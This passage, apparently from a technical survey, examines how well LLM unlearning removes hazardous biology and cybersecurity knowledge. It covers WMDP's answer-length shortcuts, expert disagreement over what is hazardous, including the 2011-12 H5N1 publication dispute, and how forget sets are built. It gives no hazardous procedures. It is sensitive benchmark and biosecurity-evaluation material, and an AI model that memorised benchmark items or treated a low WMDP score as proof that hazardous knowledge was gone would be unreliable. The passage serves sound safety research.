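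The team made two corrected subsets. One of them, WMDP-Bio Robust, omits the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. On this subset, the three models' accuracy without the question is between 27% and 34% (calculated from the published figures), which is close to chance. This is partly because the researchers removed questions that these models had guessed correctly. Another model might find clues that all three missed.

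The other subset, WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze, changes the format. The model sees the question but not the options. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and take the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a question $q$, the score is

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

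Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. The model never sees the four answers together, so it cannot choose one for being longer or more careful than the others. The researchers excluded 197 questions that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076. These still include many questions that models can guess in the ordinary format.

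### What the corrected scores change

The shortcuts inflated estimates of how much the models knew in the first place. The table gives the scores of three models from O'Brien and colleagues in the ordinary multiple-choice format. The strong filter removed more documents than the weak one.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
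| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model scores about 28 points above chance on the full set but only 18 points above chance on the robust questions, so about a third of its apparent knowledge disappears when the guessable questions are removed. Developers who used the full set to estimate hazard probably overestimated it, at least for models of this size.

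The filtered models never saw most of the relevant documents, yet they still score about 40% on the full set. If the ideal is a model that behaves as though it had never trained on the forget set, the target on these questions is nearer 40% than 25%, which researchers have generally treated as the score of a model that has lost the knowledge. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B to 31.2%, well below what it could have scored by picking the longest answer. This suggests that RMU disrupted the model's ability to answer this kind of question at all, which is different from removing the facts. The comparison with the filtered models is rough, because Zephyr-7B differs from them in training and general ability.

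O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models scored lower because they were unused to multiple-choice tests. They further trained one unfiltered and one filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after screening out the relevant biology. Both improved by only about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them remained. This suggests that the filtered models lack knowledge rather than practice with the format.

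The test format can also affect which safeguard looks better, so a ranking of methods based on a single format is unreliable. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, alters a finished model so that hazardous text no longer produces its normal activations. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the robust multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave slightly lower scores in the cloze format. This may be because circuit breaking interferes with choosing among options, which the cloze format doesn't require.

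*EvoMU* defines forgetting as one minus accuracy on the biology questions, so a method appears better as accuracy falls. A perfect score would require the model to get every question wrong, which it could hardly do without some way to recognise the right answers.

The shortcuts also weaken the withheld-question test. If the same people wrote both sets of questions, the correct answers in the private set may well tend to be long too. Part of the agreement between the two scores before unlearning may then reflect how the questions were written instead of what the model knows about biology. Checking this would require access to the private questions.

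The robust subset is a cleaner test than the full set, but it has probably lost some good questions along with the bad. A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have recognised that only one of the four statements is true, which takes knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also detects shortcuts by having three models answer without the question, and it cautions that the implications depend on how a model succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues' scores suggest that the 405 excluded questions measure some biology. Strong filtering lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with less than 9 on the robust questions. If the models had relied only on answer length and similar clues, removing biology documents from their training data should have made little difference.

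A failed experiment by the same team suggests the opposite. The team had another model rewrite the forget corpus with false information and added the results to the last stage of training, hoping to make the filtered models even less knowledgeable. Instead, the models' scores on proxy knowledge often rose. If the rewriting worked, the false biology could not have taught them correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit patterns in the answers. If so, a change of several points on WMDP may not reflect a change in knowledge.

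### Questions that mix the two kinds of knowledge

Even a test without shortcuts would be incomplete if it kept hazardous and harmless questions apart, because real questions often involve both. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that this separation makes unlearning look better than it is. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of forget and retain questions. Several of the papers tested only on WMDP, although Li and colleagues had warned that doing so could create a false sense of safety.

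Thaker and colleagues altered MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by replacing one wrong option in each question with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget corpus. They left the correct answer where it was and dropped questions containing "not" or "except", for which the new option might have been right. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, the same change lowered accuracy across MMLU by about 28 points, to near chance. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks scored below chance in every category they tested.

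Ordinary MMLU scores do not show this failure of selectivity. The model still has the general knowledge, but a single word can stop it from using it. A nurse who happens to mention the virus in a routine question could get a useless answer. The result also fits the explanation that disruption caused RMU's low biology score, since the questions themselves did not require any knowledge from the forget set.

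They found a similar problem in TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They combined a question about an author the model should forget with one about an author it should remember. A model retrained without the first author got the first question wrong and the second right, as it should. Unlearned models generally treated both authors as forgotten or both as remembered.

They also worry that researchers adapt their methods to the test. ECO uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material. Its developers reported state-of-the-art results on WMDP for the first version, but they had trained the classifier on the test questions instead of the forget corpus. Thaker and colleagues found that it was detecting the word "college", which the testing software included in the introductory line of many MMLU questions but no WMDP ones. When they removed that line, the classifier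 did worse than guessing.

Thaker and colleagues then built a classifier of their own. When trained on WMDP's corpora, it could not tell WMDP questions from MMLU questions at all, probably because scientific articles look so different from exam questions. After training on half of the questions instead, it reduced biology accuracy on the other half to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU's 31.2% on the full set. This kind of filter leaves the language model's parameters untouched, so all the hazardous knowledge is still there, and a low WMDP score does not prove that it has been removed. Keeping the knowledge in the model may be acceptable for a company that controls access to it, and Thaker and colleagues consider such filters a legitimate solution.

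### A replacement from 2026

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes WMDP++, which adds questions that are close to the hazardous subjects but safe to answer. The researchers extracted 25 categories of expertise from the WMDP questions and had GPT-5.2 write four harmless questions for each, or 100 for each domain. The new questions match the originals in technical depth and style. If a model's accuracy on them falls, unlearning has spread to harmless knowledge near the target, which a broad exam like MMLU can easily miss.

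The set has only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the four questions in each category are too few to judge that category alone. A human expert evaluated the cybersecurity questions, but the safety of the biology questions depends mainly on GPT-5.2's judgement and its developer's guardrails. A mistake in biology would matter more, since a question that is actually hazardous would count against a method for removing knowledge it should remove.

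Boundary questions test whether unlearning is selective, but not whether it removes enough hazardous knowledge. They would be most useful alongside a private set like the 122 withheld questions, which lacks such a comparison. A method that removed knowledge of the whole field would lower both scores, while one that removed only the hazardous knowledge would lower the private score and leave the boundary score nearly unchanged.

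## How experts decide what counts as hazardous

Sorting knowledge by hazard requires someone who can tell which level a question belongs to. For WMDP, Li and colleagues relied on a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop, or at least $54 for each of the 3,668 published questions.

### The review of WMDP's questions

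Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from the threat models. At least two experts from different organisations then checked every question for quality.

In a separate review, Li and colleagues asked domain experts to flag any question that seemed to contain sensitive information, and immediately excluded the flagged questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two additional specialists judged whether each question in those fields was sensitive. Lawyers also advised on compliance with US export controls.

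The quality check can catch wrong answers and ambiguous wording, and the two checkers are less likely to miss the same problems because they come from different organisations. The check did not catch that correct answers tended to be the longest, perhaps because this pattern is visible only across many questions.

The flagging rule gave every expert a veto. This makes sense when publication is irreversible, but it meant that what counted as too hazardous depended on each question's most cautious reader. The experts also used their own risk models instead of a shared definition, so two of them could flag different questions for different reasons. The rule only removed questions for being too hazardous, and Li and colleagues describe no similar step for removing questions too harmless to belong in the benchmark.

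Extra specialists catch obvious cases much more reliably than contested ones. Suppose that a share $q$ of all qualified experts would call a question sensitive, that $k$ of them review it independently, and that any one of them can exclude it. The probability of exclusion is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If two reviewers are chosen at random and either can exclude a question, a question that 80% of experts consider sensitive has a 96% chance of exclusion, and one that only 20% consider sensitive has a 36% chance. A different pair of specialists would therefore have produced a somewhat different benchmark. Li and colleagues do not say how often the two specialists agreed, or whether one objection was enough to exclude a question.

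If the 122 withheld biology questions were the only ones excluded, reviewers used the veto on about 7% of all biology questions.

### What changed after release

Li and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2024 and revised it in less than two months.

| Domain | First release | Published version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 (16%) |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 (11%) |
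| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 (1%) |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 (12%) |

In a note dated 23 April 2024 in the project's code repository, Li and colleagues said they had removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", and credited people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had also removed some cybersecurity questions because very long questions made the test awkward to run, and had fixed formatting and text-encoding errors. They gave no counts, so 247 is only an upper limit on the number of biology questions they removed as too harmless.

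At least two experts had already checked each of these questions, but they missed the error because they were looking for questions that were too sensitive, not ones that were harmless. Harmless questions do little damage in a published test, but they distort unlearning because a model that keeps harmless knowledge appears to have kept dangerous knowledge. The companies' staff may well have been right about the questions they criticised, but they weren't neutral, since such questions make their companies' models look more hazardous than they are.

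The April note describes changes to the questions but none to the forget corpus. Unless the team also removed the papers behind the deleted biology questions, developers who use the corpus are still training models to unlearn material that the team no longer considers hazardous enough to test.

### How often experts agree

A later cybersecurity project, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), did measure agreement. Three security researchers rated 430 tasks in which a model must demonstrate a known software flaw. The raters had detailed written guidelines and, on average, more than five years of practical experience. They used a four-level scale for how much work would remain before someone could use a correct answer in an attack. Levels 1 and 2 counted as safe, and levels 3 and 4 as risky.

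Any two raters chose exactly the same level in 52.5% of comparisons, and fell on the same side of the line between safe and risky in 82.4%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, with larger gaps between levels counting for more. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the tasks at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The result was 0.615, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.560 to 0.665, so the experts shared an idea of danger but differed considerably in how they applied it.

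The 82.4% agreement between pairs of raters makes the line between safe and risky look more settled than it was. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. Since 17.6% of pairs disagreed, the raters must have split on roughly 26% of the tasks. Saebo and colleagues gave each task the level the majority chose, or the rounded average if there was no majority. A veto like WMDP's would have classed every contested task as risky, so the rule for combining opinions can affect the outcome as much as the choice of experts.

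The combined ratings were still informative. Saebo and colleagues had two AI models try to build working attacks, with and without a correct demonstration. For tasks at level 4, the demonstration raised the first model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 and the second's from 21 to 26. At level 3, successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 for the first model and from 11 to 18 for the second. Nobody could run the equivalent test on a dangerous pathogen without doing the dangerous work, so ratings in biology are much harder to check.

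Stricter written criteria might reduce disagreement. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, rates each query on a four-level scale of intent, from defensive to explicit weaponisation, and combines this with another scale to give a severity from 1 to 5. A committee of language models applied the criteria, and its labels agreed with those of experts with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.96. *SciHazard* cites 0.80 as the generally accepted threshold for high agreement. But this compares models with experts, so it doesn't show that two experts would agree with each other. Clear criteria can also produce consistent labels even if they are the wrong criteria. The intent scale would be particularly hard to apply to a forget set, because a query may reveal its author's purpose, but a virology paper doesn't show how its readers will use it.

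*Dual-Use Quickscan* is a web-based tool for life scientists, with yes/no questions about the dual-use aspects of a research project and explanations and examples from the literature. A team of biorisk experts wrote the questions to stimulate discussion and raise awareness, not to produce a severity score. If two of WMDP's reviewers disagreed, their answers to a shared list like this would at least show whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

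Judgements also depend on who makes them. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* cites many studies suggesting that relatively few practising scientists are aware of the destructive potential of their work. If so, scientists assessing their own work would flag too little. WMDP's contributors were deliberately looking for hazards, so they may have flagged too much, which would fit the later removal of harmless questions.

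### The H5N1 papers

A dispute over bird flu research shows how widely specialists can disagree about the same text. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted papers on altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to model flu transmission in humans. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers.

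In November 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) quotes the board's chair, Paul Keim, saying that "everybody agreed" on this in the end. The board reversed its position in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to communicate the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision.

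The reversal alone is weak evidence that the experts were inconsistent, because they were no longer judging the same thing. The authors had revised their papers and clarified important points, and the board had new information about the spread of the virus in the wild. The board also had fewer options. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told the board that legal obstacles ruled out any quick system for giving the details to selected scientists. That left a choice between publishing in full and not publishing at all.

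The split vote is better evidence, because all 18 voters had the same revised manuscript. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority found the data "not immediately enabling", while the minority found the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". The two sides disagreed about a question of fact, whether the altered viruses were highly dangerous as well as transmissible. The majority also thought the findings could improve surveillance of the virus, but the minority doubted this would happen soon.

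Two voters picked at random would have agreed on Fouchier's paper 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous. Rates of agreement therefore depend heavily on how difficult the cases are, and papers reach a national board because they are difficult. Most WMDP questions were probably easier to judge. For the contested questions, the rule for combining votes again matters. If each voter had held a veto, any one of the six dissenters could have blocked Fouchier's paper.

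Some members also questioned the evidence they had received. Michael Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes a leaked letter in which he called the presentations one-sided. He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same type of research themselves. In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, replied that the agenda was not meant to produce any particular outcome.

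Osterholm's objection is hard to avoid in any expert review, because the people who best understand a hazardous technique often work with it, and restrictions could harm their careers. The NIH had funded the flu research and also funded scientists on the board. Michael Imperiale, who favoured publishing both papers, told Nature that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind but that he had followed his conscience.

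### Dangerous to publish, or dangerous in a model

The NSABB had to decide whether information was dangerous to publish, while a developer planning unlearning has to decide whether a model should lose it. An expert can answer yes to one question and no to the other without contradiction, because the two decisions have different downsides.

NSABB strongly supports unrestricted communication, except when someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant near-term risk, or when the risks are too great for any benefit to justify. The default is openness because withholding a paper deprives everyone of it. Unlearning affects only the users of one model, who can still read the paper, and the provider can keep the original model for approved users. Publication is also very hard to reverse, so a cautious expert might object to publishing information they would leave in a model with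 restricted access.

A model can make published information more dangerous by explaining a paper to a beginner, answering follow-up questions and combining the paper with other sources. An expert may therefore consider a fact safe to print, because determined people can already find it, but still want it removed from a public chatbot.

| | No reason to remove it from a model | Reason to remove it from a model |
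|---|---|---|
| **Safe to publish** | Introductory biology | History of bioweapons programmes |
| **Dangerous to publish** | Unpublished findings that a model has not learned and cannot work out | Sensitive details that a model already knows |

The questions in a public benchmark like WMDP have to be safe to publish but still test knowledge that a model should lose. The sensitivity review checked only whether they were safe. Li and colleagues relied on the threat models and the question writers to ensure that the questions tested the right knowledge, and the April 2024 removals suggest that this wasn't enough.

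A board member who voted to publish Fouchier's H5N1 paper to help surveillance could still want its contents removed from a public model, since surveillance laboratories can read the paper. Scientific American reports that Keim and several other members would have preferred controlled access to some of the data. Such control was impractical for a journal article, but structured access makes it possible for a model.

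Deciding what a model should unlearn also takes expertise in the legitimate uses of that knowledge. A biosecurity specialist can judge how an attacker might use a piece of virology, but a vaccine researcher or a teacher can better judge what would be lost by removing it. Li and colleagues' account of the review doesn't mention anyone assigned to judge that loss. Their experts also judged questions, whereas unlearning trains the model on documents. A paper that supplied one hazardous question may consist mostly of ordinary virology, and if a language model writes the forget set, no expert may have read the documents.

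## Collecting the documents

Experts reviewed WMDP's questions one at a time, but few projects could pay them to read tens of thousands of papers that way. Developers therefore use cheaper methods to collect documents for a forget set. They can start with the papers the question writers used, search a public site and have a language model grade the results, take all the text on a scientific field, or have a language model write the documents from scratch. The choice of method affects what knowledge a model loses and how much one can conclude from a low score on WMDP.

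### Starting from the experts' sources

For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. It includes the papers that experts used to write the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues, who later used the set to build filters for training data, report that it holds 24,453 documents. Even if each of the 1,520 biology questions in the first release came from a different paper, those papers would make up only about 6% of the set. Li and colleagues describe the set as relevant papers but do not explain how they found the rest. Researchers have to apply for a copy through a form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation).

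The matching retain set is a sample of general biology papers. Li and colleagues left out every paper in the forget set and used keywords for WMDP's six topics to exclude others on the same subjects. This keeps obvious hazards out of the retain set, but it also removes ordinary papers that use the same words. Most of the remaining papers are probably far from the hazardous topics, so they do little to protect the knowledge of ordinary virology that unlearning is most likely to damage. The team preferred Wikitext for its main experiments but released the biology retain set for others to try.

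Using the experts' sources for the forget set improves its coverage of the test, which probably explains why *SHRED* found matching words in the corpus for 92.9% of the biology questions. But it also makes the test less independent. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of unlearning, but the model still trains on the pages that contain many of the answers. A lower score therefore shows that the model has become worse at recalling those papers, and is weaker evidence about hazardous papers that no question writer used. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that many questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so the benchmark may contain too many memorised facts. The 122 withheld questions are not clearly independent either, because experts wrote them for the same project and their source papers may also be in the corpus.

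There is some evidence that a forget set can work without the documents the test questions came from. For the experiments in physics, law and economics, Li and colleagues chose openly licensed textbooks, whether or not the exam's questions came from them. They cut the books into paragraph-length pieces and removed most equations and exercises. Unlearning still lowered accuracy on all three subjects to near chance. A developer could run a cleaner test in biology by setting aside a random tenth of the papers, writing questions only from those, and unlearning with the rest.

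### Searching and grading

Much practical knowledge about computer attacks is in code and tutorials rather than journals. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues therefore searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation, for passages containing keywords related to WMDP's topics. A keyword search also returns a lot of harmless material, so they had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, grade each passage from 0 (no technical content on offensive practices) to 10 (very detailed content). They kept only passages that scored 9 or more.

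Under the grader's instructions, a passage counts as offensive if it contains procedures, details or code that would let a reader carry out an operation. A passage on the same subject doesn't count if it isn't clear and detailed enough to act on, even if it comes from a textbook or includes code. By this rule, a forget set on burglary would include working instructions for opening a particular lock but not a history of lock-picking.

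This rule suits the purpose well because an attacker gains more from instructions than from knowing that a technique exists, while students and defenders need the general discussion. But each passage must be detailed enough by itself, so the grader might reject four passages that each explain one part of a procedure, even though someone could assemble the procedure from them. Li and colleagues wrote the benchmark partly on the theory that components matter, so a filter that favours complete instructions fits their questions imperfectly.

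They also report no comparison between the grader's scores and human ratings. The experts in *CyberDualEval* chose the same level on a four-point scale in only about half of comparisons, so a language model's distinction between 8 and 9 on a longer scale is unlikely to be very reliable. The high cut-off at least makes the grader less likely to accept harmless text such as a general computing tutorial, which would train the model to forget something useful. Rejecting a hazardous passage only removes one example from the forget set.

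The resulting corpus is small. CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark*, a list of the project's data files, gives about 1,000 entries for the cybersecurity forget set, or about one for every two of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, whereas the biology set has about 19 papers per question. The comparison is rough because entries can differ greatly in length, but the small corpus may help explain why *SHRED* found matching words for fewer than half of the cybersecurity questions.

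### Taking a whole field

A developer can avoid most of this selection by treating an entire field as the target. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues made a forget set from the molecular biology texts in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this set, called Pile-Bio, in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* to develop an unlearning method meant to be harder to reverse. They used the rest of the Pile as the retain set and WMDP's biology questions as the test.

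Collecting documents by field requires only an existing collection and a way to recognise the field. The documents also don't depend on the sources of WMDP's questions, so WMDP is a more independent test here than when its own corpus is used for unlearning. But most molecular biology has nothing to do with weapons, and the forget term applies to every document in the set.

Sondej and colleagues rejected any run in which accuracy on MMLU fell by more than one percentage point, after first removing all the questions about biology and health. Removing them makes sense for comparing unlearning methods when the target is biology as a whole, but the check then can't detect the damage most likely to affect a medical student or a vaccine researcher.

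They were more careful about side effects in another experiment, which made models forget how to program in Python. They deleted the comments and explanatory text from the code so that the models would not also unlearn English. Removing the ordinary biology from a biology paper would be much harder, because the sentences about a hazard usually depend on it.

### Having a language model write the documents

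All of these methods require a suitable collection of existing text. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to work for any new domain without a specialist. The user supplies only the domain's name, such as "biosecurity", and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a set of textbooks about it.

The model first lists ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students, which gives 800 bullet points. It then writes five chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in total. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

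The content depends on what GPT-4o-mini associates with a subject's name, which is an obvious weakness. "Biosecurity" usually means protection against biological threats, so a textbook on it may say more about prevention than about weapons. Zhu and colleagues published two biology samples. One is about involving local communities in governance, and the other describes health customs around the world, including tea drinking. Their two cybersecurity samples discuss learning from past incidents and sharing information about threats. Four samples are too few to represent both sets, but none of them would have passed the rule that Li and colleagues gave their grader. All four are closer to the defensive and general knowledge that WMDP's creators wanted models to keep.

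### How the forget sets compare

Zhu and colleagues compared their textbooks with WMDP's corpora as forget sets on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They used three unlearning methods, RMU, Representation Rerouting (the technique behind circuit breaking), and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). The retain set was always Wikitext, so the main thing that changed was the forget set. They also tested simpler forget sets, such as isolated facts written by GPT-4o-mini and papers filtered by field.

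They combined forgetting and general ability in one score:

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the WMDP questions for the domain, so a drop in accuracy raises the score. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). For each combination of model, method and forget set, the researchers tried many training settings and averaged the best three. The table averages their published scores over the six combinations of model and method.

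| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP corpus | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Generated textbooks | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Papers filtered by field | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Generated facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Write-ups of hacking competitions | not tested | 4.3 |

Zhu and colleagues' description of their textbooks as comparable to the expert-curated sets is generous for biology. WMDP's papers did better in five of the six combinations, sometimes by a large margin. With RMU on Llama 3, the papers lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbooks lowered it only to 49.2%.

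The claim is more accurate for cybersecurity, but the textbooks' higher average is misleading. WMDP's passages did better in four of the six combinations, but one failure pulled down their average. Applying Representation Rerouting to Mistral with those passages reduced the model's accuracy on maths problems from 50.2% to 3.7%. Without that combination, the averages would be 17.6 for WMDP's passages and 16.8 for the textbooks.

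The cybersecurity scores also had less room to differ. Mistral started at 41.5% accuracy on these questions, so a method that reduced it to chance without any other damage would score about 19.9. With RMU, WMDP's passages scored 19.7 and the textbooks 19.5, both almost at this ceiling. The generated facts scored 22.1, but only because they lowered accuracy to 23.0%, which is below chance. The equivalent ceiling for biology is about 32, which leaves more room for a better forget set to score higher.

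Unlearning with documents from a whole field reduced general performance more than unlearning with WMDP's papers. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues identify their filtered biology set as the subset of the Pile from Tamirisa and colleagues, although their main text says that GPT-4o-mini selected the documents. On average, unlearning with this set lowered the models' accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 37% and their general scores by 17%. WMDP's papers lowered the biology accuracy further, to 34%, but reduced general performance by only 5%.

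The competition write-ups did even more damage. Tamirisa and colleagues collected them from a website where participants explain how they solved hacking challenges. Unlearning with these write-ups, using RMU, lowered Llama 3's accuracy on maths problems from 75.3% to 1.8%, while WMDP's passages lowered it to 51.8%. This may be because the write-ups contain step-by-step reasoning, as solutions to maths problems do. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of automatic grading, because the two sets also came from different sites, but it shows that collecting text from a relevant source isn't enough.

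For the Harry Potter novels, the generated textbooks averaged 28.1 and extracts from the books 15.9. The textbooks scored higher in all six combinations, but the exact margins are doubtful because some rows in the published table repeat accuracy figures from other rows. The result is plausible because the test covers facts about the stories, which an explanatory chapter may state more directly than a page of dialogue. The expert set here was just the original text, so the result is weak evidence on whether generated documents can replace documents chosen by biology specialists.

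### Why some generated sets work better

Zhu and colleagues suspected that variety mattered, so they removed steps from their process and measured how much the documents resembled each other. Asking directly for chapters on biosecurity, without subdomains, audiences or bullet points, produced more repetitive text and lowered the average score from 17.8 to 14.2. The average for cybersecurity hardly changed.

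The biology result depends on the unlearning method, though. With RMU, the most repetitive set did better than the full textbooks on both models, scoring 26.8 against 22.4 on Mistral and 20.3 against 15.5 on Llama 3. On Mistral it also beat WMDP's papers, which scored 24.5. Variety helped the other two methods enough that the full textbooks did better on average. One possible reason is that RMU pushes the model's activations on every document in the forget set towards the same random target, so it may need only enough text to identify the subject.

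The results also depend on which model writes the documents. With Representation Rerouting, a biology set that Mistral wrote for itself scored 29.0, close to the 29.4 for WMDP's papers and well above the 21.5 for GPT-4o-mini's textbooks. On Llama 3, the model's own set scored 12.7, much lower than the 21.4 for GPT-4o-mini's. The process can therefore work without a commercial model, but a developer has no good way to predict which model will write the better set.

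Judging the text by its relevance doesn't solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues sampled 5,000 examples from each set and had two large language models choose which of a pair was more relevant to the domain. In biology, both graders preferred the generated textbooks to WMDP's papers, but the papers worked better for unlearning in most combinations. The graders may have been right about relevance, since a chapter on preventing outbreaks is relevant to "biosecurity". But they had only a domain to judge by, without a written rule like the one Mixtral had for what made a passage hazardous.

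### What comparable scores show

When a generated set matches an expert set, unlearning with either one lowers accuracy on WMDP by a similar amount and with similar side effects. This doesn't show that the model lost the same knowledge in both cases. The generated textbooks stand in for documents that experts chose to cover WMDP's questions, and those questions are only a proxy for the real hazard. Even a perfect match wouldn't test whether lower accuracy on WMDP means less hazard.

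A good score from harmless documents could have two explanations. One is that unlearning spreads through a subject, so training a model to forget general chapters also removes the specialist details. This would be very useful, because a developer could remove hazardous knowledge without collecting it.

The other explanation is that the method makes the model fail whenever the subject's vocabulary appears in a prompt. Thaker and colleagues found that adding the name of one virus to unrelated exam questions ruined an RMU model's answers. A textbook about disease prevention shares a lot of vocabulary with virology questions, so using it for unlearning could cause the same failure without removing the details. The ordinary WMDP score can't distinguish between these explanations.

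Zhu and colleagues reported results for some neighbouring subjects, but not for virology, where Li and colleagues had found some of the worst damage. On average, accuracy in college biology fell from about 74% to 63% with WMDP's papers and to 60% with the generated textbooks, so the textbooks were no more selective. A stronger comparison would also test both forget sets on the withheld questions. If the textbooks lowered WMDP scores but left accuracy on the withheld questions high, their apparent success would be an effect of the test.

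Until someone runs that comparison, the expert corpus is the better choice for biology because it usually scored higher and its documents have a known connection to the threat model. Generated text is more attractive for a new domain with no expert set, but a developer should have specialists read a sample of it before relying on the score.

### Testing the choice of documents

Two papers from August and September 2026 directly examine how to choose the forget set, though for songs, books and personal facts instead of weapons. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) kept the unlearning algorithm fixed and varied the method of finding the documents. Each request named 50 works that a model should stop reproducing word for word.

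When the forget set came from an ordinary keyword-based search of a training collection, six models lost on average 21% of the passages they could previously reproduce from the requested works and 23% of those from works that nobody had asked to suppress. The search had found related text, but unlearning it affected the requested works no more than the others. Building the forget set from the exact passages in the test suppressed the requested works almost completely but also affected other works and, in some models, general abilities.

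WMDP's biology corpus falls between these two extremes, because it contains the papers the questions were based on but not the questions themselves. Its good test results may therefore be partly due to its creators' knowledge of the test, and a company that collected papers for a new hazard by keyword alone should probably expect worse results.

Jha and colleagues also found that the text of a work is rarely found only in its obvious source. Parts of one well-known pop song matched text in at least 147 documents in a single training collection, and its lyrics turn up on the web in restaurant reviews and computer code. A virology finding can also appear in review articles, news stories and lecture notes, which a forget set made only of research papers would miss. Documents containing a finding are even harder to identify than those containing lyrics, because a model can learn the finding from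 texts that share no exact wording.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied what happens when a forget set doesn't match what a model has learned. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then applied gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the forget documents, to only five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for the requested facts. It was still 0.624 for the other five facts about the same authors, almost the same as the 0.658 for facts about authors outside the request, so the partial loss of the omitted facts came only from general damage to the model.

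The researchers explain this with an approximation for one step of training on a forget set $F$:

$$\Delta L_F(D) \approx \eta \,\langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

The left side is the resulting increase in the model's loss on another set of documents, $D$. The step size is $\eta$, and $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the directions in which the parameters would move to raise the loss on each set. The term in angle brackets measures how far the two directions agree. If they agree strongly, forgetting $F$ also damages the model's knowledge of $D$, and if they are unrelated, $D$ is nearly unaffected. For the omitted facts, the agreement was no greater than for facts about unrelated authors.

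Unlearning may work differently for hazardous biology than for invented authors, because facts about viruses depend on each other, unlike an invented author's birthplace and book titles. Results on WMDP's withheld questions also suggest that forgetting can spread to nearby material. But if it spreads less than developers assume, the model will keep some of the hazardous knowledge that the forget set omits.

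Kim and colleagues then added five facts per author that the model had never learned. The probability of the requested facts fell only slightly, to 0.292, while that of facts about other authors fell to 0.412. Since the model had little to forget from the extra documents, they mostly damaged its other knowledge. The same could happen with WMDP, because researchers use its biology corpus on models of very different sizes. A small model has probably never learned much of what the 24,453 specialist papers contain, so training it to forget them may harm its other knowledge for little benefit.

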